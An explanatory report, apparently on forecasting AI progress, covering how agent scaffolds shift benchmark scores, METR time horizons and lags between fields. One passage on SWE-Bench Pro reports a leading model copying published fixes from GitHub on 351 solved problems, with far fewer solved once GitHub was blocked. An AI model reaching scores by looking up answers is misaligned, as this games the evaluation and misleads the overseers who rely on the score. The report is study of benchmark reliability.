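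METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex, then recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, nearly an even split. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if there was a difference, Codex was probably worse. Quadrupling the computing budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hardly changed its time horizon.

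The commercial agents were at some disadvantage because their makers expect a person to check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present to reply. METR also used plain GPT-5 instead of the version that OpenAI had adapted for Codex, but it doubted that the adapted version would have more than doubled the time horizon. At the recent pace of progress, a doubling takes about four months, so even a doubling would not have changed METR's trend much.

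*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest estimate. It presents a corrected edition of the benchmark that OpenAI had recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified. The researchers ran three models that anyone can download (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) on 642 problems in three scaffolds. One was mini-SWE-agent, and the other two, Pi and OpenCode, add special tools for reading, searching and editing. The choice of scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, and the choice of model for 2.7%.

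| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about units. Dan and colleagues count each attempt as 1 for success or 0 for failure and ask how much of the variation goes with the scaffold. If p is the overall success rate, then

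scaffold's share = variance of the scaffolds' average scores ÷ p(1 − p)

The three scaffolds averaged 94.3%, 92.2% and 95.2%, which gives a variance of about 0.00016. With p at 93.9%, the denominator is 0.057 and the share is 0.3%. The share is small even when the scaffold matters a great deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% in its worst scaffold and 63.4% in its best, yet the same formula gives those two scores a share of only 9%. The other 91% of the variation would come from differences in problem difficulty and from luck.

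The comparison with the model's 2.7% also exaggerates how much more models matter than scaffolds. It suggests a ratio of nine to one, but the models' average scores differed by 8.5 points and the scaffolds' by 3, a ratio of less than three to one.

Even in points, though, the scaffolds in this study mattered far less than those on the leaderboard. Scores were close to 100%, which left little room for differences. On the 51 hardest problems, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of 22 points. But on the same problems, GLM-5.3's total varied by only one between scaffolds and Kimi K3's by four, so the high scores cannot fully explain why the scaffolds mattered less.

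The scaffolds compared by METR and by Dan and colleagues also differed less in quality than those on Liu and colleagues' leaderboard. They all did the basic jobs competently, while the leaderboard includes many teams' early attempts. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when a scaffold lacks these basics by running GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified with three versions of a scaffold. The crudest version could not shorten the record of the run, retry a failed command or check the result. The fullest could do all three and could also return to an earlier state when the agent got stuck. Going from the crudest to the fullest added 13 points for GLM-5.1 and 8.5 for each of the other two models.

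Changing the model within one scaffold moved the score by only 2.5 to 5 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that scaffolds often matter more than models, but they had picked three models close together on a leaderboard, so a small difference was to be expected. They also ran each combination only twice on 100 problems, and chance could easily move such a score by three points. They have better evidence that a good model scores about ten points lower with a scaffold that lacks retries and checks.

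Models have also changed since Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024. Developers have trained them to plan, use tools and recover from errors, partly on tasks that a computer can check, so a 2026 model can do some of what earlier models needed a scaffold for. This would explain why GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did as well with a bare command line as with special tools.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) did not find that scaffolds matter less as models become more capable. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general office-assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files, and expected the most capable models to be the least affected. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 gained up to 28 points from a scaffold that planned the work first, the largest gain of any model. GPT-5.5's score varied by about six points.

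The 28-point gap should be discounted somewhat. It excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as failures halves it. The weakest scaffold also used a different web tool. Starace had switched off the models' own step-by-step reasoning to save money, which probably made a scaffold that planned for them more useful than it would normally be.

Recent models can still do badly in a scaffold that does not suit the task. Zhang and colleagues report that, on a Princeton-led leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of 50 software problems in SWE-agent but only 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. A law firm that tests a model in a general chat product may likewise see about half of what the model could do.

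Some scaffolds raise a model's score by letting it look up the answer. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, agents with internet access could find the published fix. Dan and colleagues describe a leading model that copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 of the problems it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those problems. An agent with web access may therefore outscore one without it even if it is no better at programming.

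For coding with current models, then, a forecaster can expect a competent scaffold to score within a few points of the best one. Scaffolds can still differ greatly in cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process) per solved problem in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, though its scores were only 1.5 points apart. A firm paying for thousands of tasks might care more about halving its bill than about those 1.5 points.

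### How much of the credit belongs to the scaffold

Liu and colleagues tested two scaffolds, SWE-agent and EPAM AI/Run, each with the same two models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EPAM AI/Run solved 95 more of the 500 problems than SWE-agent did. With Claude Sonnet 4, it solved 51 more.

Suppose a company switched from SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to EPAM AI/Run with Claude Sonnet 4. How much of the improvement came from the scaffold depends on which change is counted first. The new scaffold adds 95 solved problems if it is counted before the new model, but only 51 if it is counted after. The model's contribution is 44 problems larger in the second case, so the total is the same. The data don't favour either order. A forecaster can credit the scaffold with the average, 73, but this is a convention. The data do show that the newer model gained less from the better scaffold.

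Even that conclusion depends on which submissions are counted. EPAM AI/Run's result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the average of three submissions, which solved 198, 277 and 314 problems. SWE-agent solved 168, so EPAM AI/Run led by 30, 109 or 146 problems, depending on the submission. With the lowest of the three, the better scaffold would seem to matter more for the newer model. Liu and colleagues' statistical test makes it unlikely that the drop in the lead from 95 to 51 is an accident of which problems are in the benchmark, but the test doesn't account for variation between submissions.

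Which scaffold scores higher can also depend on the model. The scaffolds Agentless and EPAM AI/Run, for example, switched order when the model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o. Adjusting scores by a fixed number of points for each scaffold therefore can't make a leaderboard rank the models alone.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found a still larger mismatch on CORE-Bench, where agents must rerun the code behind published research and recover a result. Claude Opus 4.6 got all 39 tasks right in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in that scaffold but 94.9% in Codex, so the CORE-Agent scores alone would have made it seem far behind.

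The run records show part of the reason. GPT-5.4 read its answer off an image of a chart in 56% of CORE-Agent runs but only 1% of Codex runs, where it usually took the number from the program's output. Reading charts worked well after the original code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code. CORE-Agent's scaffold seems to have led GPT-5.4 to rely on charts.

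### ARC-AGI-3

Scaffolds can still matter a lot for the best models, although coding might suggest otherwise. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores, published on the same day. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing memory. The two runs also used different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model works on a problem before it acts. The table shows some of the fairer comparisons.

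| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with OpenAI's memory features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum reasoning effort, the model scored 36 points higher in the scaffold with memory features than in the standard scaffold, and the cost of the run fell from about $26,000 to $17,000. With the memory features, the model scored higher with no reasoning effort than it did in the standard scaffold at maximum effort.

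OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained how memory could matter this much. It describes an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the official scaffold of the time. After every move, that scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest moves.

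OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning from one move to the next and replaced the older part of the record with a summary when the record grew too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so the official scaffold had tested Sol under conditions it had not been trained for. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra suggest the same conclusion.

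ARC Prize defends its standard scaffold as a fair test because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes a truly general AI should be able to cope with such an interface. The standard score is better for measuring progress from one model to the next, but the score with memory features is better for judging what a business could do with Astra, since the business could turn those features on.

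Comparing models' scores from different scaffolds badly misstates how much the model itself improved. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% in that scaffold, 55 points above Sol. That gain is still very large, but the reported gap included another 37 points that came mostly from the scaffold.

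ARC Prize also tested a third scaffold, which let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra built part of its own scaffold by writing a program to find routes, then one for fights, then one to predict where the guards would walk. If models can do this for professional work, other fields may not have to wait for a software company to supply every tool. But such tools are unusually easy to build for a game that gives an exact response to every move.

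### Putting a price on a better scaffold

Score gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique. If a scaffold raises a score as much as using five times the training compute would, its compute-equivalent gain is 5.

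To calculate it, one needs to know how the score rises with training. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each tenfold increase in computing power adds 20 points. Then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(points gained ÷ 20)

EPAM AI/Run's lead over SWE-agent was 19 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 10.2 with Claude Sonnet 4. On this assumption, the better scaffold was worth about as much as multiplying training computation by 9 for the older model and by 3 for the newer one. A developer would much rather pay a few engineers to improve a scaffold than buy nine times the computing power, so scaffolds can advance quickly once someone works on them.

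The measure is reliable only if the assumed link between training and scores holds. Near 100%, hardly any amount of training adds another 20 points, so the formula stops making sense. The result also comes from a single benchmark, and a scaffold that matches the effect of nine times as much training on Python repairs may add nothing on tax returns. The measure also leaves out the cost of running the agent. Triframe has several copies of a model deliberate over every command, so some of the apparent saving in training comes from spending more on each task.

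### Gains that come only once

Developers gain only once from keeping a model's reasoning instead of discarding it, and the same is true of giving an agent access to files or letting it run tests. If a forecaster mistakes such a gain for part of a steady trend, the error grows with every year of the forecast.

In an invented example, an agent's time horizon doubles every four months because models are improving, so it grows eightfold in a year. A new scaffold that year also multiplies it by four. The total growth is 32-fold, or five doublings in twelve months, which looks like a doubling time of 2.4 months. Someone who extends that trend will predict another 32-fold rise the next year, but model improvements alone would produce an eightfold rise. The prediction is four times too high after one year and 16 times too high after two.

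One simple check is to run last year's model in this year's scaffold. If the old model's score also rises, its old scaffold was limiting it. If only the new model improves, either the model itself is better or the new scaffold suits it better. OpenAI ran this kind of check with Sol and found that the scaffold had caused a good part of the model's poor score.

METR's comparison supports using time horizons in software as a measure of models, since expensive commercial scaffolds gave no clear advantage over a simple loop. The early part of the trend is less certain. Starace notes that in the original time-horizon study, two to three weeks of an engineer's time went into tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less into tuning them for the others, and that METR treats the results as lower bounds. Pimpale and colleagues also tried to address this problem by making separate forecasts for low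 and high elicitation.

Scaffolds can keep improving after the first gain. Zhang and colleagues cite an automated method that repeatedly revised a scaffold for GPT-5.4 and raised its score on a set of command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%. They also observe that scaffolds have become more complex as models improved, and argue that a better model cannot make up for a scaffold that lacks feedback. If scaffolds keep improving, a series of one-off gains could look like a trend. A forecaster who expects the gains to continue should be able to name the next missing tool.

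How much a forecaster should worry about scaffolds depends on the kind of work. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the same models, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench but only 0.15 for a benchmark of tasks on websites, though the true value for the website tasks could be nearly 0.6 because so few scaffolds were compared. Adding more tasks would barely have made the model rankings more reliable, because the uncertainty came from the small number of scaffolds.

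Much office work happens on websites and in programs with buttons and menus. A score on such work from a single scaffold is weak evidence about the model, and a sudden rise could easily come from a scaffold that operates the screen better.

### Which of software's tools other fields have

Programmers had built most of what a coding agent needs long before coding agents existed. They keep their work in text files, which a model can search and change line by line. Version control records each change and can reverse it. Automated tests report many mistakes within minutes, and a programmer can copy a whole program and experiment on the copy. Other professions have some of these advantages.

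| Tool in software | What an agent gains | Where other fields have it | Where they lack it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text files | It can find and change exactly what it needs | Contracts, reports and court judgments | Scanned records, and data inside programs that only people can operate |
| Version control | It can undo mistakes, and a reviewer can see what changed | Tracked changes in a document | Payments, filings and emails to clients |
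| Tests | It learns quickly that something is wrong | Ledgers that must balance, citations that must exist | Whether legal advice was wise |
| A safe copy | It can experiment without harm | Spreadsheets and financial models | Patients, negotiations and trials |

The first row is the easiest for other fields to change. A law firm can put its documents where a model can search them, and a hospital can give an agent a direct way to request a laboratory result. Agents are also getting better at using programs made for people, as the rise in OSWorld scores during 2025 showed. *APEX-Agents*, a study of agents doing professional-services work cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that most failures came from how the agents organised and carried out the work rather than from gaps in knowledge. Better scaffolds might fix some of those failures without any improvement in the models.

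Scaffolds cannot as easily supply safe copies of the work to experiment on or quick tests of the results. An accountant's agent can try ten versions of a forecast in a spreadsheet and keep the ones that balance, but a litigator's agent cannot file ten versions of a motion to see which one the judge grants. Engineers could build a simulated judge, but the agent would then learn what works on the simulation, which may not persuade a real judge.

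Other fields will probably not repeat software's history step by step. Coding scaffolds and coding models developed together over several years, and early scaffolds had to make up for models that used tools badly. Accountants are starting with models that can already search, edit and recover from errors. In fields where models mainly lack access to files and programs, AI performance could stay low for some time and then rise within months of someone providing that access, faster than it ever rose in software. After that, performance would improve only as fast as the models do, or as fast as the field's professionals can find new ways to test the work.

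A forecaster who sees scores on a legal benchmark double in a year should find out whether the agents gained access to a case-law database that year. If they did, she should treat the part of the rise that came from the database as a one-time gain and estimate the trend from the rest.

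## Time horizons compared across fields

Percentage scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so a forecaster comparing AI progress in law and software can use time horizons as a common unit. If AI systems have a 50% time horizon of two hours in software and ten minutes in law, the software horizon is 12 times as long. If the forecaster knows how fast the horizon in law is growing, she can convert that factor into the number of months by which law is behind.

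### How METR fits a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks of very different lengths. In one of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, the agent has to identify which of four files is a shell script. In one of the longest, which takes a person eight hours, it has to make a program for testing financial trades run about 30 times faster.

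Skilled programmers attempted most of the tasks, and METR took the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the task counts as one hour long. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, METR fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

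Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and the slope β measures how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is 0 and the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. The average slope on METR's tasks is about 0.6, so each doubling multiplies those odds by about 1.8. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, that slope gives the following predictions.

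| Time the task takes a person | log₂(h ÷ t) | Predicted chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | −1 | 35% |
| 4 hours | −2 | 23% |

The same curve reaches 80% at about 12 minutes, which agrees with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Because h and β fix the whole curve, the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. In a later note for METR, Thomas Kwa pointed out that improving on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

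A 50% horizon describes an agent's average success on tasks of a given length, and its success can vary widely among those tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even in software, then, the time a task takes people leaves out much of what makes it hard for AI.

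### The trend in software

The table shows METR's estimates for some of the leading models since 2019.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The time horizon doubled about 14 times in the seven years from GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, or once every six months. Between o3 and Opus 4.6, it doubled in less than four months on average. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026. The long-run doubling time was still 196 days when METR (2026) combined the new estimates with the old ones for the earliest models.

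The time horizon estimate for any one model is much less certain than the growth trend across models. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The trend is more reliable because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI lengthens every model's horizon by a similar factor, which hardly changes the growth rate.

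These errors don't cancel when a forecaster compares software and law, because the two fields need separate sets of tasks. If the legal tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, law will seem closer to software than it is. The ends of the interval for Opus 4.5 are about 3.5 doublings apart, which is 14 months of progress at four months per doubling.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to nine existing benchmarks. Many published results give only an overall score, which isn't enough to work out both the horizon h and the slope β. In those cases METR assumed a slope of 0.6, as on its own tasks, and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score.

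Suppose a third of a benchmark's tasks take people 15 minutes, a third take an hour and a third take four hours, and a model scores 62%. If we assume a slope of 0.6, a horizon of two hours fits this score, because the curve predicts 86% on the short tasks, 65% on the middle ones and 35% on the long ones, which averages 62%. If the true slope were 0.3, the horizon would be 3.3 hours. The assumed slope matters far more when scores are high. A score of 90% would imply a horizon of 19 hours with a slope of 0.6, and 200 hours with a slope of 0.3.

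METR tested the shortcut on its own tasks and compared the results with those of the full method. The two usually agreed to within 25% and always to within a factor of two. The shortcut did worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The true slope for LiveCodeBench is much steeper than 0.6, so the shortcut overstated how fast horizons grew.

| Field | Examples of benchmarks | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
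| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software, mathematics and science questions | LiveCodeBench, MATH, GPQA | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a browser | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla's driving software | Not comparable task by task | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | Video-MME | No meaningful horizon | None |

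Time horizons on mathematics and science questions were similar in length and growth to those on METR's software tasks, which suggests that the software results were not an anomaly. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But doubling times varied widely, from two to six months, which is equivalent to between 64-fold and fourfold growth in a year.

The human times are also rough. For MATH, Kwa timed himself on practice questions and got 24 of 28 right. For LiveCodeBench, he relied on his memory of how long similar problems took him when he was preparing for job interviews. Errors in these times shift the estimated horizon more than its growth rate, so they make the gap between two fields' horizons harder to estimate.

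METR calculated Tesla's figure differently, counting an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task. If the car is equally likely to fail at any moment, its 50% horizon is the average time between takeovers multiplied by ln 2 (about 0.69). An average of 60 minutes between takeovers would give a horizon of 42 minutes. Toby Ord considers whether AI agents in general fail in this way in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025).

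The driving data come from surveys and tracking apps, and drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo does not publish the necessary figures. The 20-month figure therefore covers only Tesla's system, and self-driving as a whole may have improved faster.

### From a gap to a lag

Suppose the horizon in the trailing field is now h₁ and doubles every d months. After m months it will be h₁ × 2^(m ÷ d). To find when it reaches the leading field's present horizon, h₂, set the two equal and solve for m:

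lag = d × log₂(h₂ ÷ h₁)

A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the lag is about 23 months, which matches METR's description of computer use as about two years behind. The table shows the lag in months for other gaps and doubling times.

| Gap between horizons | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 20 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10-fold | 13 | 23 | 66 |
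| 50-fold | 23 | 40 | 113 |
| 100-fold | 27 | 47 | 133 |

Doubling the gap adds only one doubling time to the lag, while a doubling time twice as long doubles the whole lag. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend most of it estimating the trailing field's growth rate, even though the gap is more striking.

She must also use the trailing field's own doubling time to estimate when that field will reach software's present level. Software's doubling time can be used to calculate how long ago software was where the other field is now, but the two periods are equal only if both fields grow at the same rate. With a 50-fold gap, software doubling every four months would have been at the other field's level 23 months ago. If the other field doubled every 20 months, as Tesla's system did, it would need more than nine years to reach software's present level, and software would be even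 further ahead by then.

According to Kahn's summary, Shumer thinks gains in programming reach other fields about a year later. At one doubling every four months, a year is three doublings, so the claim would hold for a field whose time horizon is about an eighth of software's and grows just as fast.

The lag also depends on whose working time is used to measure a task's length. On a small number of problems from METR's own programs, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Suppose a researcher times legal tasks with lawyers who know the client, but software tasks with contractors who have never seen the program. If outsiders were slower by the same factor in law, this mismatch alone would add 9 to 17 months to law's apparent lag, assuming time horizons double every four months.

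### Doublings of unequal size

The lag formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested a related assumption in METR's method, that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, using a curve that could bend to fit the data.

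The curve was nearly straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat, so a 30-minute task in METR's set is barely harder for AI than a two-minute one. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curve also predicted results on tasks not used in the fitting better than METR's did, especially for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

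This doesn't undermine the overall trend in software. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, those estimates nearly matched METR's horizons. But the flat stretch makes a lag calculated from short horizons less trustworthy. The computer-use horizon was about one to two and a half minutes in early 2025, just below or at the start of the flat stretch. If computer-use tasks follow the same pattern, the next few doublings would come quickly and the later ones more slowly. Nobody has shown that they do, and each field could have its own flat stretches.

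### What happened to computer use

METR's data on computer use ended in March 2025, so later benchmark scores can show whether the field kept pace. The record score on OSWorld rose from 24.5% to 72.6% in about 13 months, beating the AI Digest survey's forecast for the end of 2025.

To compare this with steady growth in time horizons, we can use METR's slope of 0.6 and assume, for simplicity, that all the tasks take people equally long. From a starting score of 24.5%, a time horizon that doubles every four months predicts a score of about 70%, and one that doubles every seven months predicts about 50%. Both predictions would be lower if the tasks varied in length. If they varied as much as in the earlier example, from a quarter of the middle length to four times it, the four-month prediction would be 62%, and the actual score would imply a doubling time of about three months.

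So METR was right that computer use was improving about as fast as software, at least for the rest of 2025, and computer use may have been catching up slightly. But the calculation assumes a slope. If the true slope on OSWorld were 1.2, the same rise in scores with tasks of equal length would mean a doubling time of more than seven months.

Some of the gain may also have been a one-time improvement. OSWorld found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of sampled failures, often after the agent had planned the right steps. Fixing these clicks could quickly raise scores on short tasks but help much less with long ones, where agents can fail in other ways.

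In OSWorld's own human tests, people completed 72.36% of the tasks, and the best AI system had roughly matched that rate by the end of 2025. The tasks are simple, so this result is weak evidence about work that takes an hour or more. The lag formula predicts that in early 2027 the computer-use horizon will reach about 100 minutes, roughly the software horizon in March 2025. Testing that prediction would require longer computer tasks.

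### When longer tasks are not harder

In some fields, the time a task takes a person hardly affects an AI system's chance of success. On Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, even though the model got almost a fifth of the questions about the shortest videos wrong.

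METR suspected that long videos might contain a lot of irrelevant footage, so it ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, CG-Bench, which records how much of each video is needed for the answer. The length of the relevant footage also made little or no difference to the model's accuracy. A question about a long film may need no more reasoning steps than one about a short clip. Running time is also a poor measure of human effort, because people can skip through the film.

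Price can also be a misleading guide to how hard a job is for AI. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did not do noticeably worse on more expensive jobs. Kwa says he still doesn't know why, since price should reflect an engineer's hours reasonably well.

METR uses time horizons only where the time a task takes humans predicts whether models succeed at it. It excludes a benchmark from its main comparison if more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25, and recommends reporting plain percentages instead. This is sensible, but it leaves only the fields where the method works, so their agreement can't show that the rest of the economy will follow the same trend.

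*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much broader study, suggests that the rule would exclude a lot of office work. The study gave 41 language models examples of more than 6,000 tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. People with experience of the work judged whether a manager would accept each answer without changes, and estimated how long the task would take a person.

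Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. A task ten times as long lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, or about 0.08 per doubling, a third of METR's minimum slope. When Mertens and colleagues fitted one curve to all of METR's results in the same way, they got a slope four times as steep as their own. They calculated that errors in the reported task times could explain the difference only if those times were typically wrong by a factor of about 5.5. They think the nature of the work is a more likely explanation, because METR's tasks are more like puzzles with definite answers.

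The survey's format may also make long tasks look easier than they are. Every task had to fit into a written prompt, and the models could write at most 700 words per answer. A judge who reads a few hundred words may miss faults that would show up during two days of real work.

Because the curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat, a small rise in success greatly increases the length of task that models can do at a given success rate. Mertens and colleagues found that this length doubled every 2.7 months for the leading models, faster than in METR's software trend. That implies tasks about 22 times as long each year, yet over the same period the success rate on tasks of a fixed length rose only 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

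If success fell as steeply with task length as it does on METR's tasks, the same yearly improvement would give a doubling time of about 20 months. A forecaster could therefore describe this progress as faster than in software or as slow as in Tesla's self-driving, depending on how steeply success falls with task length. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure the change in success rates, which avoids this problem.

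For law, the slope was 0.07 per tenfold increase in task length, with a standard error of 0.20, so these data can't show whether longer legal tasks are harder for AI. The estimate comes from only 600 ratings. Putting such data into the lag formula can't give a useful estimate of how far law lags behind software. It would be better to forecast the share of answers that lawyers accept.

### Fields missing from the comparison

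METR acknowledges that its choice of benchmarks probably favours fast progress. Researchers tend to build benchmarks where they expect models to improve soon. Kwa says METR mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Benchmark tasks are also easier to check than most real work, which makes them easier to train on.

The lag formula depends on whether time horizons on real work are only shorter by a constant factor or also grow more slowly. A constant factor adds a fixed delay. For example, if horizons were ten times shorter on real tasks than on benchmark tasks, and both doubled every four months, the delay would be 13 months. If horizons on real tasks grew more slowly, the delay would get longer every year.

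Kwa and colleagues found some evidence for a constant factor. They scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources and circumstances that change while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. However, all these tasks were marked automatically, so the test could not cover work that has no exact definition of success.

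Evidence from actual use, however, suggests slower progress. Tesla's driving data were the only part of METR's comparison that did not come from a benchmark, and they showed the slowest progress. Naam draws a similar conclusion from records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google. This evidence is limited, since the Tesla data concern a single car maker and the OpenAI and Google records cover only a few months. It still justifies giving meaningful weight to a slower growth rate when forecasting for work that computers can't grade.

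Management and nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are almost entirely missing from its comparison. Mertens and colleagues partly fill this gap. The slope for their management tasks was −0.28 per tenfold increase in length, close to the average for all jobs, while the slope for their healthcare practitioner tasks was indistinguishable from zero. But they included only work that a language model could help with in writing, which excludes tasks such as calming a frightened patient or settling a dispute between colleagues.

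For physical work there is hardly any trend to extrapolate. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A forecaster could measure the gap between this and the model's software horizon, but could not calculate the lag without knowing how fast the coffee horizon is growing. Nguyen and Fithian also suggest that human time may not be the best measure of difficulty for robots. A person can pick up a slippery cup in a second, but that doesn't show how hard the task is for a machine.

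### Too few long tasks

The software trend has become harder to extend. In January 2026, Kwa warned that METR had too few tasks longer than two hours to test future models, and that experts had estimated how long most of its long tasks take people, rather than timing anyone doing them. If those estimates were consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

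By May, the leading models had reached the 16-hour limit of what METR could measure reliably. Adding longer tasks, as Kinniment and colleagues did in November, solves only part of the problem. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate with the time a task takes humans beyond the present range. Among longer tasks, difficulty could again rise very little with human time, so that a small gain in ability would raise the horizon sharply, or it could rise steeply, so that the horizon would seem to stall.

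Kwa also doubts that a horizon of months or years would have a clear meaning. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas people who work on something for months usually consult others. He asks whether an AI system with a three-year horizon would need as much feedback from a manager as a person does, or none at all. METR's earlier tasks couldn't be used to answer this question because they didn't involve working with a person over several exchanges.

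High reliability is hard to measure on tasks of any length. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. This is a serious obstacle to forecasting in auditing or medicine, where an 80% success rate may be useless.

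METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster can't use the test-design result in the lag formula, because METR's method needs some successes to place a model on the curve.

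## Features that make a field resemble software

Time horizons can show roughly how far law is behind software, but they don't explain why software got ahead. The most widely held explanation, which Kahn gave, is that AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check easily.

### How a model learns from checkable work

A language model first learns to predict text that people have written. Developers then improve it by *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error. In one common version, the model learns to repair programs.

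1. The developer gives the model a broken program and asks for a repair.
2. The model makes eight attempts, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
3. A computer runs tests on each attempt. Two attempts pass and earn a reward of 1, and six fail and earn 0.
4. The training software subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each attempt's reward. This leaves 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure.
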